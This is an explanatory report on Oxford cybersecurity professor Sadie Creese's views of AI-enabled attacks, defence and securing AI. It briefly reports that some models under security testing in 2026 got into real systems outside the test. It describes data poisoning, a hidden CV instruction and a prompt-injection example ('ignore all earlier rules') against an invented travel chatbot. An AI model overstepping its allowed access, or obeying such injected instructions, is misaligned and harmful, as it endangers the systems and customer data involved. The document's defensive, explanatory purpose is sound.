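# Sadie Creese on how artificial intelligence changes cyber threats

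## Who Sadie Creese is and what she has said in interviews

Sadie Creese is Professor of Cybersecurity at the University of Oxford. Much of her research deals with how organisations detect cyberattacks and how much harm those attacks can do. Since 2020 she has also argued publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) helps both attackers and defenders, and that it needs protecting itself. Most of her public work on AI has appeared with the World Economic Forum (the Forum), which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

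### Career and posts

Creese took her first degree in North London and her master's and doctorate at Oxford, according to Worcester College, Oxford's *Professor Sadie Creese*. She then worked in business and as a research scientist for the UK's Ministry of Defence, according to her biography at the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. She moved to Oxford on 1 October 2011 from the University of Warwick, where she directed e-security, according to the University of Oxford's *Sadie Creese* podcast page.

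Her teaching at Oxford includes threat detection, which means finding signs that an attack is under way or has already succeeded. Some of her research concerns the people who do this work. Her departmental biography, the University of Oxford's *Sadie Creese*, lists a 2018 workshop paper with four colleagues on what security staff think of sonification, the turning of data into sound so that an analyst can listen for trouble. She also studies the insider threat, meaning harm from someone with legitimate access, such as a salesman who copies the customer list before he resigns.

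In her work on organisational risk, Creese tries to predict losses. The Oxford Martin School's *Professor Sadie Creese* lists among her subjects "cyber-value-at-risk", an estimate of what an organisation stands to lose from attacks, and the simulation of how ransomware spreads (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The insurer AXIS has sponsored part of this research, including models of systemic cyber risk, the risk that one failure or attack spreads through shared technology and suppliers to many organisations. For example, if criminals shut down a payroll company, hundreds of employers can't pay their staff, even though their own systems were never breached.

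Creese is the founding director, and still a director, of the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (the Capacity Centre), which studies what a country needs to defend itself and works with governments to provide it. She also directs the Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection, which deals with attacks on AI systems. She sits on the steering committee of the Forum's AI Governance Alliance and used to sit on the advisory board of its cybersecurity centre. Because she is one of the Forum's own advisers, its short, friendly write-ups of her remarks are not an independent check on what she says.

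### Three questions about AI

The World Economic Forum's biography, *Sadie Creese*, lists "the insider threat and threat to AI" as an interest of hers. The Oxford department's biography is much the same but has "threat from AI" instead. One of them may be a typo, but the two phrases describe different problems, and she has worked on both.

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) or generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code) for some or all of the work. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write a faultless letter in your bank's name.

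Defenders can use AI too, though they may not gain as much from it as attackers do. The obvious use is threat detection. For example, a bank's software can flag a card that is used in Oxford and, ten minutes later, in Lima. Defence also includes cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it. With or without AI, a hospital shows this resilience if it can switch to paper charts while engineers rebuild its records system.

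Threats to AI belong under the security of AI, which means protecting AI systems, their data and their outputs from attack. People often confuse this with using AI for defence, since "AI security" can mean either. For example, a shop that stops strangers from getting other customers' addresses out of its service chatbot is working on the security of AI, while a shop that uses AI to spot stolen cards is using AI for defence.

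An attacker can target an AI system while it is being trained or while it is in use. Data poisoning corrupts the data the system learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. For instance, scammers report their own messages as "not spam" thousands of times until the mail filter lets them through. Adversarial manipulation gives a trained system a crafted input, as when a job applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling the screening software to rank it first. Both kinds of attack enlarge the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. A new internet-connected doorbell, for example, enlarges the attack surface of a house.

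### Whose statement is it?

Creese's name is attached to three kinds of statement about AI, which are not equally good evidence of her views. She speaks for herself in interviews and on panels. Her reports with the Forum, beginning with the 2020 report, have several authors who are jointly responsible for the text. The Capacity Centre publishes in its own name.

Statements from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre are easy to mistake for quotations from Creese, its founding director. In autumn 2025 the centre held a three-day conference in Oxford on AI and cyber resilience. Its *GCSCC AI Cybersecurity Conference Outcomes Report* (2025) summarised the discussion, including the points that AI is increasing the scale and frequency of cybercrime, that police forces generally seem ill-equipped to deal with it, and that AI experts and cybersecurity experts still work largely apart. The report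 attributes none of these points to Creese, though she may well agree with all of them. Similarly, the line "We are at an unprecedented turning point for cybersecurity" comes from the centre's announcement, *GCSCC Hosts AI Cybersecurity Conference* (2025), and is not a quotation from her.

### Interviews and panels, 2021 to 2025

Creese's spoken remarks are the most clearly her own, but most of them survive in print only as single sentences that a reporter or press officer picked from something longer. These sentences are decent evidence of what she chose to stress and when, but they don't show how she reached her views or what evidence she had for them.

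The earliest of these appearances is even less informative. On 9 November 2021 the Information Security Forum (ISF), a security industry body unconnected with the World Economic Forum, released a podcast in which its chief executive, Steve Durbin, interviewed her. The ISF's *Sadie Creese — Minimising Your Attack Surface* (2021) lists "deep machine learning" among the topics, along with current threats and the education of business leaders. A second ISF description, *Minimising Your Attack Surface*, adds supply chains, the effects of the pandemic and modern dependence on technology. Neither gives her opinion of machine learning, and no transcript seems to be public. The episode does show that she was discussing the subject publicly a year before ChatGPT came out.

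Creese's best-known line comes from an interview at Davos in January 2023, when she said "There's a gathering cyber storm" and added that it was hard to anticipate how bad it would be. Feingold (2023), in *Experts at Davos 2023 call for a global response*, introduces the remark with economic and geopolitical instability, then discusses ransomware, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and state-backed hacking by Russia and North Korea. Neither that article nor Oxford's own account of the interview, *Professor Sadie Creese speaks at Davos, WEF23* (University of Oxford, 2023), mentions AI, so she was probably not referring to it, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT about seven weeks earlier.

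A survey the Forum launched at that week's meeting fits the same reading. In it, 86% of business leaders and 93% of cybersecurity leaders thought geopolitical instability was likely to lead to a catastrophic cyber event within two years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023), the war between Russia and Ukraine had added to this fear. The "storm" is therefore a poor example of an early warning about AI. Creese drew a lesson about resilience from it. "There is no such thing as a hundred percent security," she said, and organisations had to plan for insecurity.

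She did mention AI in a short Forum video from about this time. According to the summary of the World Economic Forum's *‘There is no such thing as 100% security,’ says this cyber expert*, she said that growing reliance on new technology, "such as digital currency and AI", increases the "potential attack surface". The Forum gives no date. The title echoes her words of January 2023, and Oxford's news item on the Davos meeting of January 2024 links to a Forum video of her speaking before that event, probably the same one. If so, it dates from January 2024 at the latest. Her claim is modest and hard to dispute, since any new system an organisation depends on gives attackers another target. The summary includes AI only as an example and mentions no weakness specific to it.

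At that 2024 meeting, on 18 January, Creese joined a panel called "How Can Cyber Defenders Win?" The programme entry, in the World Economic Forum's *Lograr la seguridad y la cooperación en un mundo fracturado*, lists generative AI among the changes that had widened the gap between organisations that can withstand attacks and those without the money or know-how. Her published quotations, however, are about cooperation. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Sadie Creese speaks at World Economic Forum on cybersecurity* (2024), she argues that defenders must build relationships before a crisis so that help arrives quickly, and that countries need to agree on minimum standards in order to trust one another. Feingold and Hoad (2024), in *Cybercriminals and cyber defenders are battling online*, quote her on the need to "defend each other's public infrastructures". They also describe criminals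 using AI for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and defenders using it to spot anomalies, but they do not attribute these points to her.

Creese's remark about leaders dates from the same week. The World Economic Forum's *Reflections on Davos 2024* (2024) reports her saying that "investing in cyber-risk fitness in our leaders" is a good place to start. The remark appears in a passage on the shortage of cybersecurity skills, with no stated link to AI, though she may have made that link during the panel. Digital Watch's *How Can Cyber Defenders Win?* (2024), a summary that software generated from the panel's recording, connects her call to improve leaders' cyber-risk fitness with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) and with ransomware aimed at senior executives. Digital Watch warns that it can't guarantee the accuracy of these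 summaries, so this one is only a lead to check against the recording, not a source for quoting her.

If the same summary is roughly right, the general claims about AI came from her fellow panellists. Jürgen Stock, then head of Interpol, described criminals using AI to work faster and on a larger scale. Gary Steele of the software company Splunk expected AI to make defence cheaper for organisations with few resources. Creese said that experts do not fully understand systemic risk, and that simulations suggest losses larger than any single organisation's reserves could cover.

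Creese's fullest published remarks on AI from a live event date from March 2025, when she spoke at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas. HumanX's *Sadie Creese* lists her as a speaker, and Expert Insights, a publication for buyers of security products, quoted several sentences. She described a "big rush towards exploiting AI for brilliant reasons", but said that organisations lacked discipline about "how you move from experimentation to live operations" and that many were now discovering "shadow AI" on their premises.

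By shadow AI she meant AI that had entered live operations without being planned, so that the security team and the people responsible for risk could not set policies for it or monitor it. *5 Big AI & Cybersecurity Takeaways from HumanX 2025* (Witts, 2025) shortens the quotation and defines the term as "unsanctioned AI deployments". Her own description seems wider than that. For example, a marketing department might get permission to try out a chatbot, and six months after a successful trial the chatbot might be answering real customers without anyone having told the security team. That is shadow AI as she described it, even though management approved the trial.

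Unlike most of the Davos lines, this remark includes some reasoning. The risk arises because people start relying on a tool before those whose job is to protect it find out. In the published extract, she gives no figures for how common this is, only "a lot of organizations." It is a practitioner's observation, plausible and easy to check in any one company.

In her published remarks from HumanX, Creese also did not say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, a question that occupied much of the security discussion there. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant said that attackers' use of AI was still "very rudimentary" and that defenders were getting more out of it. Evan Reiser of Abnormal Security thought criminals had the advantage for now but that defenders would catch up.

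### Since 2025

No substantial interview with Creese from 2026 has been found. The Forum held a session on her subject, "Cyber Defenders in the Age of AI", at Davos on 21 January 2026, but she was not on the panel. Digital Watch's *Cyber Defenders in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the panellists as Jessica Rosenworcel, Nadav Zafrir, Jill Popelka and Marc Murtra, with James Harding as chair.

The gap matters because the subject changed in 2026. In September Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. Martin (2026) reports this in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, but adds that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers had been issuing security fixes. By December the NCSC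 was using stronger language, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

Creese did not anticipate this shift in her spoken remarks, but nothing she said conflicts with it. Her point about live operations has held up best. Martin also reports that in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing the security skills of their models, some of the models got into real systems outside the test, mostly by simple methods such as logging in with exposed passwords or keys. Creese had been talking about companies adopting AI tools, not laboratories testing their own models, so her remarks were not a prediction of these incidents. But the separation between experiment and live operation, which she had complained about in Las Vegas, failed in these tests. She said almost nothing in the interviews about the balance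 between attackers and defenders, and her reasoning on that is in the 2020 report.

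## The 2020 expert study of AI, attackers and defenders

In November 2020 the World Economic Forum and Oxford published *Future Series* (2020), a study of how four technologies would change cybersecurity over the following five to ten years: AI, quantum computing, digital identity, and the spread of internet connections to almost every kind of device. Creese signed the foreword with Jamie Saunders and Louise Axon of Oxford and William Dixon of the Forum. The jointly written AI chapter contains the fullest argument about attackers and defenders published under her name.

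### How the researchers worked

The study took 14 months and drew on more than 100 people from business, government, universities and civil society, according to the World Economic Forum's launch release (2020). The researchers held workshops and structured interviews (the release also lists surveys) and asked whether current methods of managing cyber risk would still work with the new technology. They concluded that these methods would work if companies and governments acted together, and listed 15 actions for them to take. AXIS sponsored this research too, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford report released as part of World Economic Forum’s Annual Meeting* (2020).

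Findings of this kind are expert judgement, like locksmiths' predictions of how burglars will work in ten years' time. Locksmiths know which locks open easily and what tools are on sale, so they can describe ways in that an outsider would not think of. But they can't say how many burglaries there will be, and some have a financial interest in the answer because they sell locks.

The study's AI chapter gives no probabilities, no count of how many experts held each view and no dissenting opinions. The hundred experts covered four technologies, so probably far fewer of them spoke about AI. Some also had products to sell. The report's acknowledgements include four people from Darktrace, a company that sells AI-based threat detection, and a Darktrace article is one of two sources for the claim that attackers will use AI at every stage of an attack. The only source cited for the statement that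 evidence of real attackers using AI was "limited but growing" is a set of predictions from the antivirus company McAfee. Many other footnotes cite academic papers, but the chapter offers little evidence for its account of what criminals were already doing in 2020.

### What attackers gain

Creese and her co-authors expected AI to help attackers in three ways. Automation would let them attack faster and reach more victims with less expertise and effort. Better analysis would let them predict a victim's weak points and how the victim's defences would react. AI would also help them hide. The report cites laboratory evidence for this from Anderson and colleagues (2018), who had trained software by trial and error to alter malicious files until a machine-learning detector no longer flagged them.

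A diagram in the chapter follows one attack from start to finish. In an attack on an accountancy firm, for example, software reads the staff's social media profiles and writes an email in the style of someone they trust, while other software probes the firm's systems for a way in. Once inside, the malware learns when the network is usually busy and contacts its operator only then. It guesses passwords from words in the victim's documents and works out the shortest route to the target data. Finally, it steals only the valuable files, so that less data leaves the network.

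Human attackers already did all of this in 2020. AI would change the labour involved, which matters most in social engineering, or tricking people instead of breaking into machines. A criminal could send the same clumsy email to a million people, or spend a day researching one finance director and write her a convincing letter. If software does the research and writing, a million people can each get a convincing letter. The authors also discussed deepfakes, noting that thieves had "allegedly" used voice-mimicking software in a major theft. They thought deepfakes would probably be used in ransomware attacks on individuals.

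They also speculated about attacks that no human had thought of, comparing them to the strategies, new to human players, that DeepMind's AlphaGo had found in the game of Go. The analogy is loose because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a company's network has neither. But a single step of an attack, such as getting a password to work, is closer to a game.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can also use AI to find and help fix software flaws, sort alerts so that analysts see the serious ones first, set decoys for intruders, cut off an infected machine within seconds, and help investigators work out who was responsible for an attack. The biggest change is in threat detection. Older antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known threats, so they miss anything new. A system that has learned what normal activity looks like can flag an attack that nobody has seen before.

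The 2020 study notes that research on recognising "normal" network behaviour helps defenders spot anomalies, but attackers can use the same research to learn how to "blend in".

One of the accountancy firm's computers usually sends about 300 megabytes of data a day to the firm's cloud storage, nearly all of it in office hours. The detector raises an alarm if the daily total passes 500 megabytes or if data leaves at night. A thief who copies 10 gigabytes of tax records at 3 a.m. sets it off immediately. A more careful thief can avoid the alarm by watching the traffic for a fortnight, using the same kind of software as the defender, and then sending 50 megabytes each lunchtime to an account with the same storage company.

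At that rate, though, the theft takes 200 working days, and on any of them somebody might notice the thief for some other reason. The detector slows the theft from one night to about nine months but doesn't stop it. In the last step in the diagram, AI picks out the files that matter. If those come to only 500 megabytes, the thief needs ten days.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because Creese and her co-authors don't weigh the difference in what attackers and defenders can learn from the same research. The firm has months of records from all its computers, while the thief has to break in before learning anything and may see only one machine.

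### Arms race, cost and contagion

The chapter describes blending in as one part of an arms race. If each side uses AI to predict the other's moves, an advance by one prompts a response from the other, and aggressive automated defence might provoke more aggressive attacks. Some old defences could also become less effective. Cutting a sensitive machine off from the internet, for example, works partly because an intruder's malware can't then receive orders, but malware that makes its own decisions doesn't need them.

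The authors feared that many organisations would be unable to afford the new defences needed in an arms race and would fall further behind. They wanted governments and business leaders to find ways to make them affordable. Poorly defended organisations also add to systemic cyber risk, because they share software, suppliers and infrastructure with others. In the worst case, several essential industries fail together and no alternative provider is left. The report uses the term "hidden cyber-resilience deficit" for the unseen part of this danger.

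AI can also cause this kind of failure without an attacker. If fifty hospitals rent the same automated defence and it misclassifies their prescription software as malware, all fifty could lose their prescriptions at once. The chapter also calls for measures to secure AI itself, through secure design, life-cycle management and incident management of the algorithms.

### The launch, the lecture and the book chapter

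At the launch, Creese said the research "points to the likelihood of systemic cyber-risks" and to a possible resilience deficit "if no action is taken". Her quotation in the release refers to "new technologies" in general and does not mention AI. Dixon made the more alarming claim in the same release that "the criminals of the future can easily exploit these emerging technologies".

She and Saunders discussed the report in an online lecture with Charles Godfray, director of the Oxford Martin School. The event took place on 11 March 2021, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Sadie Creese, Jamie Saunders & Charles Godfray in conversation* (2021), though Oxford's podcast page lists the recording under 8 June. In the automatic transcript, the Oxford Martin School's *Emerging technology and systemic risk*, Godfray asks about AI and Saunders describes a "cat and mouse game". Saunders says the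 report's conclusion on who will come out ahead is essentially "we don't know".

The transcript doesn't label its speakers, but judging from the context, Creese said that attack tools were spreading through a global market and getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people could mount attacks. She was describing ordinary criminal commerce and didn't mention AI. She also warned that organisations often can't see which suppliers they all depend on, and argued that people should stop pretending they can understand and engineer for everything, and build resilience instead. When a listener asked whether the growth of new technology should slow down, Saunders favoured slowing it slightly. Creese put the benefits first, but accepted some slowing if proper oversight required it.

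In 2020 Creese also published her own chapter on the subject, "The threat from AI", in *Artificial intelligence and the law*, edited by Baker and Robinson. Its headings list better targeting and more persistent and covert attackers under "AI as a weapon", much as in the Forum report, and new vulnerabilities and the "polarisation of wealth" under "AI as an environmental threat". The joint report's categories were therefore probably her own as well, though the headings can't show what she concluded about them.

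### The forecasts and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

The study's most general forecast was that malicious use of AI would accelerate and become more sophisticated within a few years, and this has happened. According to IBM (2026), one in four malicious breaches in the past year were AI-enabled, an increase of 56%, which implies about one in six the year before. The figure is only a rough guide because it depends on victims and investigators recognising the use of AI, and a well-written email doesn't show whether AI wrote it.

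There is also better evidence now that one system can carry out a whole attack of the kind in the 2020 diagram, which was largely conjecture at the time. Adam Beaumont, interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute, described a test in which a model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that this would take a skilled professional 20 hours. Beaumont said in Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* that no model had done this before. The institute tested a second model weeks later. A simulated network is easier to attack than a real company's network with staff watching it.

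Speed, scale and even clever personalisation don't prove that an attack used AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, spread from network to network with no human help and reached between 3 million and 16 million computers. Another piece of malware, Emotet, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and replied in their names. Neither needed AI, so the 2020 report gives AI too much credit for what ordinary automation could already do.

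The forecast did well on social engineering. Deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware make up most of the AI-enabled breaches IBM counted. The narrower prediction about deepfakes in ransomware attacks on individuals remains open because IBM studies organisations.

The forecast that attackers would need less expertise has been the least accurate. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of online crime forums, found that criminals had widely adopted AI coding tools, mostly for the routine programming that any illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results from the tools without real skill. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh, presenting what was probably the same research, said that most forum members lacked the basic technical knowledge to use AI effectively for cybercrime, and that specially made "dark AI" products had made little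 impact.

That may not last, because AI companies' safeguards were part of the obstacle, and models able to finish a 32-step attack require much less of the person using them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that he was most worried by "the growing accessibility of potent cyber capabilities to new actors". The forum study is good evidence about ordinary criminals up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

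Other forecasts are hard to test. If AI made intruders stealthier, victims should take longer to find them. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that organisations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days longer than in 2025. But this small increase could have many causes, and defenders were using more AI too. No event could disprove the warnings about failures spreading between organisations, because they describe only what "could" happen, without giving a date or size.

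### Who has the advantage?

The authors declined to forecast whether attackers or defenders would win, so the study cannot be judged right or wrong on that central question. By 2026 others were willing to answer it, but they disagreed with each other.

In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC explained why he thinks attackers have the advantage. He argued that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and automated tools are good at tasks like that. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to approve each step and take responsibility for it. Martin reports that Chismon also said a company's board would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a defender's mistake.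 An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails.

In their 2020 study, Creese and her co-authors expected defenders to answer fast attacks with fast automated responses, but wrote little about what happens when those responses are wrong. Chismon's agency is still pursuing automation. Computer Weekly describes its plan for AI agents that find and fix weaknesses, possibly without human help. Chismon thinks such systems aren't ready to be relied on yet.

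In the World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (May 2026), Akshay Joshi, who heads its cybersecurity centre, said that AI "has the potential to shift the balance towards defenders". The Forum reported that organisations using AI extensively in security cut the average cost of a breach by up to $1.9 million and its duration by about 80 days.

SmartCitiesWorld's *How AI can give defenders a competitive advantage* attributes these numbers to IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, compared companies whose security teams used AI with companies whose teams did not, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. In the 2026 edition, the saving was $1.93 million but the time gained had shrunk to 65 days, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach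 Report* (2026).

A comparison like this can't show that AI caused the difference. Companies that buy advanced security tools probably also have more staff, better backups and more practice, all of which make breaches shorter and cheaper. The 2026 sample was 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), so it leaves out every attack that AI prevented. IBM also sells security services. The Forum's case studies have a related weakness. Accenture, for instance, cut the time for one kind of security analysis from 15 minutes to under one, which saves labour but doesn't show that fewer attackers got in.

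The record patching of summer 2026 supports the defenders' side more strongly, and attacks had not risen comparably by September. Chismon's argument applies least to patching. A software maker looking for flaws in its own code also gets a clear answer about whether a flaw exists, and can test the fix before any customer depends on it. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work with the NCSC, likewise lists hardening systems among the main uses of AI in defence.

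The quiet summer is still weak evidence, because breaches take 247 days on average to find and contain, and many that began in July 2026 would not come to light until 2027. A fix also protects nobody until someone installs it, and Chismon's objection applies here too, since installing it means changing a live system. A large software company may therefore gain a good deal from AI, while a small hospital that uses its products only has more updates to install.

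According to IBM, one organisation in four still had no AI or automation in its security operations. The Forum found a similar gap, with 77% of organisations using AI in cyber operations. This is close to the unequal access that Creese and her co-authors feared, but neither figure shows whether the remaining organisations couldn't afford the tools, as the 2020 report predicted, or hadn't bought them for other reasons.

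## Her guidance to leaders on adopting AI securely

The 2020 study mostly covered how attackers and defenders use AI, and included little on protecting AI itself. Creese addressed that subject in *Why we need cybersecurity of AI*, a December 2023 article for a Forum series by members of the AI Governance Alliance's steering committee. She is the article's only author, and the Forum states that the views are hers alone, so it is the best source for her own thinking on AI.

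### The case she made in 2023

Creese wrote that whenever a new technology spreads, we can expect people to find ways of making money by attacking it, and that this will include AI. AI systems are open to data poisoning and will also have the same programming errors as other software. An intruder who exploits one of these errors can take over the computer and move on into the rest of the business. The harm depends on what people use the AI for, and she expected the uses to include critical infrastructure and systems that lives depend on.

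She then linked security to ethics. Creese expected attackers to make AI systems misbehave on purpose, perhaps to demand a ransom, so keeping a system's decisions fair and lawful would also require keeping attackers out. People tended to see these as separate jobs. A bank might spend months checking that its lending model treats men and women alike, but if someone quietly alters the model afterwards, those checks no longer apply. Security is therefore part of responsible innovation, because without it a company can't promise that its AI will keep any quality it was checked for, such as fairness or accuracy.

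She concluded that leaders have "a fiduciary, as well as an ethical, responsibility" to keep their investments in AI from unmanageable cyber risk. A fiduciary responsibility is the duty of someone who looks after other people's money or interests, so she was telling directors that carelessness with AI could wrong their investors as well as the public. She cited no law or court case for this, writing only that there is "surely" such a duty.

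She advised boards to start by checking that the security controls they already pay for can also cover AI. In 2024 they should hold a table-top exercise, in which executives talk through an imaginary attack involving a compromised AI system. They might also need a backup plan in case nobody can undo what a corrupted model has learned, which could mean being able to switch the model off. Specialists still lacked good methods for detecting compromised AI, and she thought they would develop the missing tools only if there was "market demand".

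The link between security and ethics is the best part of the article. The evidence is thin, even for a short opinion piece. Creese says examples of vulnerable AI systems are increasing but doesn't name one. But she is frank about a difficulty for her own advice. She says calculations of a company's exposure "may be inaccurate" because experts don't understand well how effective security controls are.

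### The 2025 white paper

In January 2025, the Forum and the Capacity Centre published a longer, joint statement, the white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. Creese is one of its five lead authors, with Louise Axon, Jamie Saunders, and the Forum's Akshay Joshi and Joanna Bouckaert. According to the Capacity Centre's *AI and Cyber*, organisations that work with the Forum on cybersecurity had asked in 2023 for a closer look at AI. The researchers again relied on workshops and interviews. They thank about a hundred people, including many heads of security at large companies and some employees of firms that sell security products.

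Creese and her co-authors sum up their advice as "shift left, expand right and repeat". On a timeline of an AI system's life, with design on the left and daily use on the right, shifting left means building in protection before launch. Expanding right means watching for attacks after launch and being ready to recover, since some attackers will always get through. Firms have to repeat both steps because the technology and their uses for it change.

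The white paper also explains that companies end up with shadow AI when trials drift into live use or when suppliers add AI features to software the companies already have. It calls for "adequate discipline" in the move from experiment to operational use. When Creese spoke on the same subject in Las Vegas two months later, she was repeating a position she had already taken with her co-authors.

She and Joshi summarised the white paper for the Davos audience in *Securing innovation* (January 2025). They warned that AI "magnifies" an organisation's attack surface. They advised firms that already use AI to map where they use it and add "bolt-on" protection, and said others may need to weigh risk against reward before they start. The article credits the white paper's other three lead authors as contributors, so it isn't independent of the paper.

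### How many organisations check their AI tools

To show the need for this advice, Creese and Joshi cited a survey in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). In it, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, which the Forum called a paradox.

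This is less of a paradox than it looks, because the survey asked which technology on a list would affect cybersecurity most, and the AI option covered "AI-driven detection and response" as well as malicious use. A security chief who was pleased with a new AI detector would have ticked the same box as one who feared AI-written malware. So the 66% doesn't measure how many people saw a danger, though the 37% is worrying on its own.

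The survey ran in September and October 2024. The World Economic Forum received 409 responses from 57 countries and kept 321 after checking the participants' qualifications. Its account of the method mentions no random sampling, and people who answer a Forum survey on cybersecurity probably care about the subject more than most, so the share among all companies may well have been lower. The Forum's *Understanding complexity in cyberspace* reports that 69% of the smaller organisations in the survey lacked adequate safeguards for deploying AI.

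A year later the figure had risen from 37% to 64%, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Its 804 qualified participants came from 92 countries and included 316 chief information security officers. Forty percent reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% only once, while 29% had no process and 7% didn't know.

The rise is too large to be chance, but different people answered, and in 2026 they had two ways of saying yes, whereas the published results for 2025 show only "yes" and "no". More organisations were probably checking, though the number may not have nearly doubled. The white paper recommends repeated checks, so 40% is the better measure of how many were following its advice. That figure still doesn't measure the quality of the checks, since a one-page form sent to the supplier counts the same as a month of hostile testing.

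### The seven steps in an invented case

The white paper gives senior managers a seven-step procedure. This report illustrates the steps with an invented holiday company, Larkfield Travel, which has 200,000 customers. Larkfield wants a chatbot that answers questions such as "When does my coach leave?" An outside supplier runs the language model (the software that reads and writes the text), and Larkfield would connect the model to its customer records, which include passport numbers.

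Larkfield starts with its own circumstances. It buys its AI from a supplier but is still responsible for security. The risk is higher because no employee will check the chatbot's answers to customers, and because criminals can sell passport numbers. Larkfield then works out the reward, and expects to save £150,000 a year on its call centre.

In the third step the company looks for weaknesses in each part of the system, from the data going in to the answers coming out. It finds a serious one in the input, where someone could type an instruction to ignore all earlier rules and list every customer flying to Málaga on Friday. This adversarial manipulation is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to be the person chatting, because they could put the instruction in an emailed complaint that the chatbot reads later.

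Step four is to trace the harm. The authors suggest using a "harm-propagation tree", a diagram in which each harm branches into the further harms it causes. Axon and colleagues developed such trees from cyber-insurance claims in 2019. At Larkfield, a leak of passport numbers leads to letters to customers and a report to the regulator, then to lawyers' bills, a fine and cancelled bookings. The company estimates the total cost at £3 million.

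Next, Larkfield needs controls. It can adapt some it already has, for example by adding the chatbot to its list of equipment and deciding in advance when to switch it off. It also needs new ones, such as filtering what people type and monitoring the chatbot for odd behaviour. But the most useful control in this case is an old one, which is to have the database release only the booking of the customer who has logged in, and never a passport number. The database itself has to enforce this rule, because a crafted message might override the chatbot's instructions but can't make it reveal data it never received.

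In step six, Larkfield's directors compare the remaining risk with the reward and decide whether to accept the risk. Step seven is to repeat the process regularly. If Larkfield lets the chatbot issue refunds next year, an attacker could use it to steal money as well as data, and the old assessment won't cover that. The World Economic Forum warned in 2026 that, without strong oversight, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks themselves) can accumulate excessive privileges.

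### Weighing risks that nobody can measure

Larkfield can't settle step six by arithmetic alone because it doesn't know how likely a leak is. If the chance is 1% a year, a £3 million leak means an expected loss of £30,000 a year, far less than the £150,000 the chatbot saves. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is £300,000, twice the saving. The expected loss equals the saving at 5%, and nobody has the records to tell whether the chance of a leak from a new kind of chatbot is above or below that.

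Creese admitted much of this in 2023. The white paper adds that the benefits of AI may also be unclear, which makes an accurate comparison "challenging". It says a firm should at least establish what it hopes to gain, and should review the decision often.

Creese has also worked on better ways to calculate cyber risk. The University of Oxford describes a model that links a firm's controls to its assets, the kinds of harm it might suffer and its cyber-value-at-risk. The researchers did an initial check of the model through interviews and focus groups with people in security and insurance. Creese also co-wrote *A System to Calculate Cyber-Value-at-Risk* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022). Any such calculation needs evidence of how often attacks succeed and what they cost, and there are far fewer past cases for AI systems than for, say, stolen laptops.

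The white paper's advice on business processes is a more convincing reply. It says that a firm that can't be sure its AI is secure should arrange the processes and data around it so that a failure does less damage. With the restriction on its database, Larkfield might lose £200,000 in a successful attack, mostly from the cost of investigating it. Even if that happened every other year, the expected loss would be £100,000 a year and the chatbot would still be worth having, so the directors no longer need to know whether the chance of a successful attack is 1% or 10%.

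This doesn't work for every use of AI. If a system controls a chemical plant, there may be no cheap way to cap the damage. Creese and her co-authors also tell firms to trace harm to customers and to society, but to base the final decision on their own rewards and tolerance for risk. They don't discuss the objection that this can leave out harm to people outside the firm. Larkfield's £3 million, for example, includes the fine and legal fees, but not the time its customers will spend replacing their passports.

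### Competition and time

Larkfield's rivals may already have chatbots. The World Economic Forum acknowledged in 2026 that the rush to adopt new AI features often outpaces security. The white paper itself includes a statement from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, that "innovators will succeed, while resistors will vanish". A director who believes him won't want to complete all seven steps before adopting AI.

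Creese and Joshi say leaders should see security as a foundation for growth, not a barrier to innovation, and the white paper predicts that successful businesses will turn it into a competitive advantage. Neither text gives an example of a company that won customers this way. The white paper's more useful remark is that cautious buyers may face fewer risks because people know more about a product's flaws by the time they buy, though this depends on others buying it first.

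The authors also don't estimate how long the procedure takes or say which parts to keep when there isn't time for all of it. A firm like Larkfield that is in a hurry should restrict the database first, because that might take one developer a week, while a full study of possible harms, involving lawyers and front-line managers, could take months.

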